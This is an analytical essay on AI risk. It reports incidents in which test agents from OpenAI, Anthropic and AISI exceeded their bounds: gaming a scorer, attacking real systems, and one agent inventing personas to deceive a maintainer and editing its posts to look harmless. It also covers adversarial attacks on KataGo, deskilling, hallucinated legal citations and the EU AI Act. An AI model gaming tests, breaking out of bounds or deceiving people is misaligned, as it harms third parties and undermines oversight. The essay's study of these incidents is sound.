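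The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to obtain a secret string called a flag, and under the instructions any other method counts as a failure. But an estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which left many agents with an impossible task.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. One of them concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for help where other agents could read it. About 1,200 agents came to use the same place as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

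Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, but the agents spent days trying to fool one, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to look for information about it.

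The first reports gave a simpler explanation, with Fortune (2026) writing in July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. TechCentral.ie objected that "we just don't know that", because the account came from OpenAI, an interested party. Wijk and colleagues then looked at 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 had written about getting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 about finding solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

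An AI model did this sorting, and the researchers didn't have time to check it in detail. The agents' actions are better evidence for the revised explanation. They could already produce every flag, so they had nothing to gain from stealing flags, but they might have gained something from learning how the scorer worked.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a third vetoed a plan to e-mail a real person for access to a dataset. No agent tried to warn a human, and the researchers found at most six that considered it.

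OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, settled on seven questions with the researchers, and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers had six days on its premises and couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the rest, to read most of the logs, and they warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The message counts come from a copy of the board itself, so they are more reliable than anything the researchers infer about motives.

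A similar incident may have occurred on DseWiki, a German programming site. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI agents took over the site and posted more than 18,000 messages there, and that the EU is investigating. An AI wrote the OECD summary, so it is weak evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

### Three companies that Anthropic's models took for targets

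After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that helped run the tests.

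A different model breached each organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company with the same name as a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In each of these runs, it wrote at some point that the system was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, Mythos 5 had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

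Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model "pursuing a goal of its own", and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, in which a model's aims differ from what people want. According to Anthropic, a model that kept going after recognising that a system was real did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But in its detailed account, Anthropic reports this reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs and gives no comparable explanation for the other two.

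Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs reached the open internet, so we can't tell how often the models attacked real systems when they could.

### The UK government's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of these runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

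Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. But these runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions it had left behind. So 9 in 43 probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would start taking such actions without that help.

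In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions.

AISI says that nobody told the agent to deceive, and that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". It also says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent took the people to be real. Both AISI and Anthropic have said they want METR to review their incidents.

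### Were the testers to blame?

Luciano Floridi thinks that the danger of AI lies in what people do with it, and these incidents give this view a good deal of support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating in unexpected ways as early as May and causing an outage in early July.

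Floridi, quoted in Startmag, grants that the Hugging Face case was a major event in engineering terms, which he thinks is far more important than "the ghost story". The article adds that a company can minimise its own responsibility by presenting such an event as unpredictable, while advertising what its models can do. That is a reason to be careful with what OpenAI says about itself, but AISI, which has no models to sell, reported similar behaviour.

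All three organisations made mistakes, but the mistakes don't explain everything that happened:

| Incident | What people got wrong | What this doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI missed warning signs and gave many agents impossible tasks. | The instructions ruled out other methods, and many agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds. More than 90% of those active on the board at its height joined anyway. |
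| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access when they did. | Opus 4.7 carried on after it had recognised a real system, while the research model stopped. |
| AISI's tests | AISI left the internet open, didn't watch the runs live, and sometimes wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution. | In some runs, an agent went out of bounds although it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. |

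Anthropic's incidents come closest to pure human error, because the models acted on false information from Anthropic, though the four Opus 4.7 runs don't quite fit that explanation. Human error explains much less of the Hugging Face case, where the agents had clear instructions and wrote that they were breaking them. AISI's case falls between the two, because nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone.

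Different models behaved differently after the same mistake by testers in AISI's runs, and apparently in Anthropic's, which suggests that the mistakes weren't the whole explanation. This evidence is weak, because Anthropic's models faced different tasks and AISI's five quieter models may just have been less capable. But Anthropic evidently thinks the models matter too, since it plans to train them not to go to the lengths Mythos 5 did, as well as to fix its test environments.

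Careless testing explains why the agents could reach real systems, and the agents' pursuit of their task explains why they attacked those systems. The two explanations conflict only if someone claims that one of them is complete. A fire inspector can likewise blame both a faulty heater and the landlord who fitted no smoke alarm.

Floridi could reply that people also trained the models, so whatever the models did was a human failure. But then any harm done by a machine would count as human failure, and the label wouldn't help us judge how dangerous the machine is. "Misuse" is also an odd word for what happened, since nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI wanted to attack anyone. AISI concludes that harm can come from capable agents exceeding their authority as well as from deliberate misuse.

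### Getting the score by other means

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what the agents did "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. A genie in a story grants a person's wish in a way the person would never have chosen. It can do this without malice, and so can a machine that searches for ways to reach a target. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

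The genie comparison fits AISI's case better than the one at Hugging Face, because a genie follows the wording of a wish. The agents that OpenAI was testing broke the wording of their instructions to pursue a passing score, and OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Training by reward might produce this habit, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including cheating that nobody noticed. But this is a guess, because the investigation that OpenAI had agreed to did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

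Some agents also gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked, which suggests they weren't simply maximising their own scores. One agent with plenty of its budget left hesitated to end its run. After others pressed it, it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The coffee planner would have nothing to lose in that position, but it would have no reason to help the others either. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to work together in some cases, which may be why they did so here. It's therefore hard to say what goal they had, and treating such agents as machines with one fixed goal could mislead us about what they will do next.

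Floridi can accept much of this. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, describes agents that "carry significant consequences, without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Such agents could have broken into Hugging Face, so his theory of agency fits the incidents better than his view that the serious risk is human misuse.

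The incidents fit less well with Floridi's theory of enveloping. The agents worked for days on a plan nobody had given them, in systems nobody had prepared for them. Under that theory, machines without understanding should struggle in such conditions. Floridi could answer that computer networks suit programs much as a car factory suits robots.

For most of that time, though, hardly anyone was resisting. Most of the agents on the board had already stopped, probably because something outside had shut them down, before Hugging Face locked out the rest. Some of the locked-out agents noticed that their access no longer worked and wrote that they would wait. In AISI's most serious case, a suspicious maintainer was enough to stop the agent. The incidents show that agents can carry out long, complicated attacks on people who aren't looking, but they don't show that agents can beat people who fight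 back.

### Do the logs show motives?

In February 2026, months before these incidents, El País' *Simular conversaciones no es suficiente* argued that people describe AI in words the evidence doesn't support. It was responding to a Davos talk in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari credited AI with autonomy and a will to survive. The article said that today's systems process text and images statistically, have no goals or desires of their own, and haven't been shown to "decide" anything or to have "learned to lie".

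Others have made the same complaint about the Hugging Face incident. VUB, a university in Brussels, reports that its professor Ann Dooms criticised the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing the agents as three successive "AI civilisations". Some writers are already careful with their wording. The Decoder, for example, put "motives" in quotation marks when it reported METR's call for independent investigations of such incidents.

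This caution is warranted for feelings. When agents found the message board, one of them wrote "OH MY GOD!", and Wijk and colleagues say that agents expressed great excitement. But language models learn from human writing, and people write like this when they discover something, so the exclamation is no evidence that the agent felt anything. We also can't assume that an agent's stated reasons are its real ones, since Claude 3.5 Haiku described a way of adding numbers that it hadn't used.

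The agents' behavior is harder to explain without goals and beliefs. They tried for days to disguise their cheating, although OpenAI's actual scoring would have accepted their flags at once. To explain why, we have to mention the grader that they had read about and wrongly expected. If a person did this, we would say they were acting on a mistaken belief in order to pass. Someone could use different words, but would still need to say that the agents represented a grader and chose their actions accordingly. El País's claim that AI systems have no goals is therefore plausible only if a goal has to be something a conscious being wants.

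Whether an agent "deceived" anyone depends on more than its actions. At Hugging Face, the agents mostly tampered with records to fool an automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to escape human notice. The agent in AISI's test did write to a real software maintainer under false names. If it represented him as someone it could mislead into approving the code, "deceived" is a fair description, whether or not the agent was conscious. If it treated him as a character in the exercise, it was doing something more like bluffing at poker. AISI can't yet tell which, so El País's caution is justified here. But the maintainer faced the same risk in either case, because approving the code would have put it into software that other people use.

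## What harms come from relying on machines that perform without understanding?

Most people use AI for tasks like translating a letter, reading a scan or drafting a document, which have little to do with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Luciano Floridi thinks the serious dangers lie in this ordinary use. He warns that people will hand over responsibility along with their tasks, become dependent, lose work, rearrange the world to suit machines, and give power to whoever owns the hardware. He usually adds that the machines understand nothing, but his warnings may not depend on that claim. We can test each warning by imagining a machine that does the job exactly as well and also understands it. If the harm would still happen, it comes from how well the machine performs.

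### Responsibility, dependence, work and power

In TPI's *Qual è la morale dell'Intelligenza artificiale*, Floridi says that people who confuse performance with understanding end up delegating responsibility as well as tasks. One way this happens, he told the Italian news agency Adnkronos in October 2026, is that someone whose job is to approve a machine's proposals will, after a thousand of them, click without looking. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, and the clerk agrees because the software is nearly always right. Her manager relies on her, and the applicant can't find anyone who made the decision. Floridi wants a person "in command", who sets the aims, judges the results and answers for them.

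People would be just as tempted to approve a machine's loan decisions without checking them if the machine understood loans. Managers also sign what competent assistants give them. Floridi sees a difference in that nobody is there to answer when someone asks a statistical system why it did something. But a machine that understood loans perfectly could still have no job to lose and no money to pay a fine, so understanding alone wouldn't make it accountable.

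He also worries about the effect on people's standards. Software that shortens hospital appointments can be useful, he told TPI, but it does harm once speed comes to define a good appointment. In Avvenire's *Il filosofo Floridi* (2026), he adds that AI systems optimise what people can measure and discard the rest, such as patience with a confused old man. A hospital manager who knows what patients need can do the same damage if she has a target for appointments per hour.

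People can also become dependent on these machines. Floridi compares asking a chatbot about insomnia to taking a medicine without reading the instructions, except that a doctor is responsible for the medicine. He says that when a whole society is this lazy, it develops a dependence that is hard to reverse. For example, a company that has dismissed its translators can't easily go back if the price of the software doubles. Only machines that work well create this dependence, because people keep the alternative when a machine works badly.

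In 2017 Floridi wrote for Project Syndicate that AI threatened any job in which a person serves as an interface, for example between documents in two languages or between symptoms and a disease. An employer only has to compare costs. If translating a contract takes ten hours and checking a machine's version takes two, one person can do the work of five, whether or not the machine understands contracts. Cheaper translation may bring in more contracts, so the other four translators wouldn't necessarily lose their jobs. If the machine's work never needed checking, the fifth translator's job would be at risk too. The machine's failings therefore protect some work, and Floridi expected new jobs for people who check its translations.

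He feared at the time that AI would divide society into a few patricians and a large underclass, and suggested a "robo-tax" to pay for support. In May 2026 he told Avvenire that mass unemployment is only one scenario. He said societies will become more unequal if shareholders keep the profits, but the same profits could pay for training, shorter hours and an income for people between jobs. He says hospitals currently use AI to employ one fewer nurse or doctor, when they could spend the time it saves on patients. He may be right, but hospitals cut staff for many reasons, and he offers no figures that separate the effect of AI from the others.

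The remaking of environments to suit machines, which Floridi calls enveloping, does depend on something the machines lack. He told Adnkronos that nobody taught the dishwasher to wash up as people do. People changed the plates, the detergent and the kitchen around it, and he thinks the same is now happening to society. If a dishwasher could safely wash gilt-edged china, nobody would have to buy new plates for it. But what it lacks could be a gentler spray rather than understanding. People also adapt to machines that perform well. Floridi told Scienza in rete, an Italian science magazine, that researchers now avoid words such as "delve" because readers associate them with chatbots.

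Floridi told Adnkronos that the facts have already settled how intelligent AI will become, because language models solve problems without understanding them. He thinks the open question is who controls the electricity, chips and data centres. He expects access to AI to spread while control becomes more concentrated. He uses "control" to mean owning the equipment, knowing how to use it well, and being able to challenge an automated decision or switch to another provider. These concerns would apply even if machines did understand. But how capable machines will become still matters to his argument, because he says supercomputers let their owners try out new molecules and military strategies before others can, and the size of that advantage depends on how good the machines are.

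Floridi's 2017 article also mentions the risk of delegating sensitive tasks to "stupid" agents. A lack of understanding should matter most in these tasks, because a machine might succeed for years and then fail in a situation that a beginner could handle.

### The Go program that loses to a trick

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player loses a group of stones when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo by having it play many games against a fixed copy. This attacker could get the output of KataGo's network for any position, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

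A program trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, which KataGo then fails to protect. Human experts have learned this trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

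A weakness this simple ought to be easy to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each one:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the trick | Some of KataGo's training games start from positions in which an opponent is using the trick. | KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 92% of games. |
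| An arms race | Over nine rounds, KataGo learns to resist the latest attacker and the attacker learns to beat the new KataGo. | One new attacker won 90% of games. Another won 81% after less than 5% of the computation that KataGo had needed. |
| A different network | The researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type that language models use. | Ring attacks still beat it. |

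The defences helped somewhat. Attackers generally won less often when KataGo searched more deeply, and the best attacker against a May 2024 version won 56% of games at a very deep search setting. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or pattern of stones inside it. A novice who has heard how to defend a ring can cope with all of these, whereas KataGo had to learn them more or less one by one.

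This is the clearest case in which a lack of understanding seems to cause the failure. A player who understands that a group dies when the opponent surrounds it knows that the group's shape makes no difference. People have blind spots too, and an optical illusion still fools us after we have learned how it works, but people who know about an illusion can allow for it, for example by using a ruler. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from KataGo's training, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent who plays this way.

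Failures like this matter most where somebody gains by finding them, as when a thief probes a bank's fraud detector until something gets through. Software that looks for tumours doesn't usually face an adversary, but its conditions can still become unfamiliar by accident when a hospital buys a new camera or starts to treat a different group of patients.

Floridi told Scienza in rete that there is little truth in the idea of AI as a black box, and that it should be explanation enough if a system produces the intended output. KataGo did so against almost everyone, and people who accepted that as an explanation would have missed its weakness. Floridi's view is surprising because he believes that machines understand nothing, which gives him more reason than most to ask how they get their results.

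### Doctors who worked without the software

Hospitals usually rely on a human expert to catch a machine's strange mistakes. If the expert loses skill by working with the machine, that protection gets weaker. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software watches the same video and draws a box around anything suspicious. Several large trials have found that doctors detect more growths with such software, according to Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*

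Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used the records of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres to study how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of the 648 they did without AI (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A fall of that size would mean doctors found adenomas in 60 fewer people among 1,000 patients.

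It isn't clear that the doctors had become less skilled. Nobody assigned patients at random to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Rosenbluth notes that the doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after the software was introduced, and may have paid less attention to each. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was also much larger in some centres than in others.

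Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies in which they used the software, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*. That is better than the 22.4% they later managed without it, but worse than the 28.4% they had managed before they began using it. If the software helps, something must have lowered the results in the assisted examinations too. It might have been a loss of skill, since the doctor still has to steer the camera and get a proper view of the bowel wall, but different patients or hurried examinations could also explain it. Romańczyk has said that the team couldn't tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, and they didn't check whether the decline was permanent.

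*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on work by Okumura and colleagues, calls their findings a reassuring signal. Still, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey doesn't show whether that fear is justified.

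People may also fail to acquire a skill at all. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment with programmers who were learning to use a new software library. Centrum.cz reports that Anthropic followed 52 developers, and that those who simply adopted the AI's code scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without AI. Those who asked the AI for explanations did better. How people use the machine therefore seems to matter a good deal, at least while they are learning.

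Doctors could lose skill this way even if the machine understood what it was doing, because a brilliant colleague who pointed at every adenoma would leave them with just as little practice. Robert Wachter, who heads a department of medicine in San Francisco, asks whether the loss would matter, since new technology has often made old skills unnecessary. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, answers that AI needs people to supervise it over the long term. Developers train it on the world as it is at one moment, and it may do worse as the world changes. Ahmad's point is the stronger one for machines like KataGo, which can fail without warning. If doctors can no longer find growths unaided, a hospital may discover a fault in its software when nobody there can do the job well without it.

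### Court decisions that don't exist

Some lawyers no longer look up cases themselves, though they still know how. In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, and their filing cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the court questioned them, they handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. In it, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI invented.

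Charlotin had counted 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In April he told KIOS, in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), that the rate was rising, but it has since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He doesn't consider invented citations a major problem and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

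The true number is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many fabrications probably go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions of American state trial courts never reach the databases that researchers search. No one knows how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI, so we can't use the count to work out how often AI gets citations wrong.

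The fall could also mean that the mistakes have become harder to spot. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases. In 53% of them the cited case didn't exist, in 26% the filing misdescribed a real case, and in 20% a quotation was false. A clerk can expose an invented case by searching for its name, but somebody has to read the decision to find out that a filing misdescribes a real one.

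Good performance causes part of the harm, because it leads people to think they needn't check a machine's work. Charlotin told KIOS that the problem arises because "AI is just too good — but not perfect". Every lawyer would check a chatbot's citations if half of them were wrong, but if only one in 200 is wrong, a lawyer may check a hundred, find nothing and stop. The errors that remain can be expensive. In March, a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs.

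The rest comes from how AI generates text. Charlotin explains in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that citations always follow the same format, so an AI can easily fill in the template with a case that never happened. A person who knows what a court decision is could do this only by lying or misremembering. But software can prevent many of these fabrications without understanding the law, by looking up each citation in a database and rejecting those it can't find. Lookups help much less when a case is misdescribed, because catching the error requires working out what the judge decided. If developers fix the easy errors first, a growing share of those left will be errors that take understanding to prevent.

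The Straits Times also reports that a Louisiana lawyer's clerk found false quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, and fined him $1,000. We can safely infer that the lawyer thought Claude was more reliable than it was. He may also have believed that it understood its mistake, but he could have relied on it without believing that, as people do when they follow a satnav into a river.

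Floridi blames such users. He told Scienza in rete that AI is like a horse, and that if he ends up in the wrong place because he wasn't paying attention, the fault is his, not the horse's. This seems right for lawyers, whose profession requires them to read what they cite, but it is harsher on people without a lawyer. In 60% of the American cases that Legal Reader describes, the litigants were representing themselves, often presumably because they couldn't afford a lawyer. They had access to AI but little idea of how to check what it wrote. By Floridi's own account, this is a difference in control, the inequality he thinks matters.

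### Two mistakes about machines

Floridi's warning about confusing performance with understanding gained a prominent supporter in 2026. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which the Pope signed on 15 May, is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. According to Floridi in Fanpage.it's *L’enciclica del Papa sull’IA, l’analisi di Floridi*, paragraph 99 states that AI systems imitate some functions of intelligence without understanding what they produce, and that their so-called learning is statistical adaptation without inner growth. Floridi said this passage struck him most, perhaps because it matches what he has argued for years, and he praised the Pope for refusing to describe AI as if it were human.

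Their agreement adds no evidence that the claim is true, and the experiments on Claude left that question open.

Floridi was less happy with paragraph 98, where the Pope describes AI models as grown more than built and their inner processes as partly unknown. He thinks this brings back the mystery that paragraph 99 removes, because the computation is known even though its meaning is opaque. Engineers can indeed list every multiplication that a model performs. But the Pope's wording seems fair, because a hospital needs to know when its software will fail and can't learn that from a list of a trillion multiplications.

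Floridi thinks the practical danger of crediting a machine with understanding is that people will trust it with the wrong things. He told Adnkronos that if he believes a system reasons, he may let it make a decision, whereas if he knows it is a statistical engine, he may give it a task but will keep the judgement for himself. His example is software that decides which hospital patients to treat first. It may do well on average and fail in the individual case where the decision matters most. Suppose a man with chest pain is frightened of hospitals and so insists that he's fine. An experienced nurse might notice his fear, and someone who thinks the software understands illness will expect it to notice too, even if nobody has tested it on a patient like him.

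The opposite mistake is to conclude that a machine can't do much because it doesn't understand what it is doing. A hospital that rejected the colonoscopy software for that reason would probably miss growths the software could have found. A student who chose a career in translation because no machine understands poetry might find that most of the paid work was translating instruction manuals, which machines can do. A company that regarded an AI agent as only a text predictor might give the agent passwords it would never give a new employee. The break-in at Hugging Face was equally harmful whether or not the agents that carried it out understood what they were doing.

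Floridi mostly avoids this mistake. He expected "stupid" machines to take over office work long before language models could write a decent letter. But in 2017, while assuring readers that the scaremongers were wrong, he also wrote that future smart technologies would be "as stupid as your old car". Machines that stupid could still be more capable than the car, but readers could easily conclude otherwise from the comparison.

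Courts can correct the first mistake one filing at a time, and most of the lawyers involved have lost some money and been embarrassed. The mistake becomes more serious when many people rely on the same system. Floridi told Avvenire that something harmless for one person can become a powerful force when a single system deals with millions. If one doctor tends to overlook a certain kind of growth, her own patients suffer, but if popular software overlooks it, patients suffer wherever the software is used. People get less warning of the second mistake, because they seldom test a machine for an ability they are sure it doesn't have.

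Anyone deciding how far to rely on a machine can avoid both by testing it on the actual job, including rare cases, and by asking people to try to break it. These tests don't require deciding whether the machine understands anything, though doubts about its understanding can suggest what to try. Someone who doubted that KataGo understood what it means to surround a group of stones would have had good reason to test it with an unusual shape.

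## Do law and safety testing need to know whether a machine is intelligent?

The European Union's AI Act regulates artificial intelligence without defining intelligence. Lawmakers needed a description that companies could use to work out whether the Act applied to a product, and a theory of thinking wouldn't have helped with that. AI companies and independent testers faced a similar problem when deciding how capable a model could become before it needed stronger safeguards. Lawmakers, companies and testers mostly look at how a system was built and what it can do. This is enough to decide which machines to inspect, but it helps less with deciding whom to blame when a machine causes harm or predicting what it will do in a situation nobody has tested.

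### An AI system in seven parts

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system in one long sentence, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this sentence into seven parts. Here is how a spam filter, one of the Commission's own examples, meets them:

| Words in the Act | What the Commission takes them to mean | The spam filter |
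|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | It runs on computer hardware and software. Quantum and even biological computers count. | It is a program on a mail server. |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | It can produce an output that no person controlled or specified exactly. | Nobody sorts the e-mails by hand. |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It may go on learning while people use it, but it doesn't have to. | It counts whether or not it learns from users' corrections. |
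| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers can write a goal into it, or people can deduce one from its behaviour. | Its goal is to misfile as few e-mails as possible. |
| "infers [...] how to generate outputs" | It gets its way of producing outputs from data, or from knowledge that experts have encoded. | It learned from e-mails that people had labelled "spam" or "not spam". |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | It produces at least one of these. | It predicts whether an e-mail is spam. |
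| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | It has some effect on its surroundings. | The e-mail ends up in a different folder. |

None of this requires understanding, although people also use the words "objectives" and "infers" about minds. The Commission allows an objective to be deduced from behaviour, so a system can have one without wanting anything. A company couldn't escape the Act by repeating El País's argument that AI systems have no goals of their own.

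The Commission calls the capability to infer indispensable for an AI system. It cites an international standard that defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", but under that standard a premise can be raw data. By this definition, a spam filter reasons when it uses the words of an e-mail to choose a folder. Floridi would dislike this vocabulary, but the Act does not depend on it, because a lawyer determines whether a system infers by looking at how its developers made it.

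A phone that plays chess better than a master could fall inside or outside the definition, depending on its chess program. The Commission excludes, for example, a program that looks ahead and scores positions with a ready-made formula, because it doesn't need to learn from data. A program that scores positions with a neural network did learn from data, so it presumably falls inside. The definition separates the two by where their skill came from, not by how good they are or whether they think, so they could be classified differently even if they played exactly the same moves.

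The boundary isn't very clear either. The same guidelines list search methods and early medical expert systems among the techniques that let a machine infer, even though people wrote those systems' rules and a chess engine mostly searches. They also suggest that an optimisation method used for many years is probably just basic data processing. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide the hard cases.

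The Act's definition resembles the three criteria for agency that Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004, except that adaptiveness is optional. It therefore covers a language model whose weights never change after release.

The Commission expects the Act to impose no requirements on the vast majority of systems that meet its definition of AI, because its requirements depend on the risk a system poses. Software that recommends films and software that screens job applicants may work in much the same way, but a mistake by the second can deprive someone of a career. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that amendments in 2026 postponed the full rules for high-risk systems until August 2028. The text of those amendments, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the definition of an AI system unchanged.

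### Capability, with computing power as a stand-in

The Act treats models such as GPT-6 Astra differently, because a developer can't foresee everything people will use them for. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is close to what Legg and Hutter meant by intelligence, but the Act doesn't call it that.

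The strictest rules are for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks to, for example, public health or security that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide that a model has an equivalent impact, using criteria such as the number of weights and the size of the training data. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication).

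A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token: two when the network processes the token and four to calculate how to correct the weight. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Nobody thinks the extra five trillion tokens make the model a different kind of thing. The threshold is useful because a company can calculate the number of operations before training begins, but can't test what a model does until there is a model to test.

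Computing power is only a rough guide to capability, though. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of training, and a model can do better if it reasons for longer before it answers. The European Commission's *Recital 111* allows for this by describing the threshold as an initial one that should change with the technology and be used alongside benchmarks of what models can do. But Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act that took effect on 27 July.

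The Commission also uses the amount of computation used in training, with a lower threshold, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is only an indication. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, however much computation its training took, and a model below the threshold may still count if it is good at enough different tasks. Officials therefore use computation to choose which models to examine, then classify them by what they can do.

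### How GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical"

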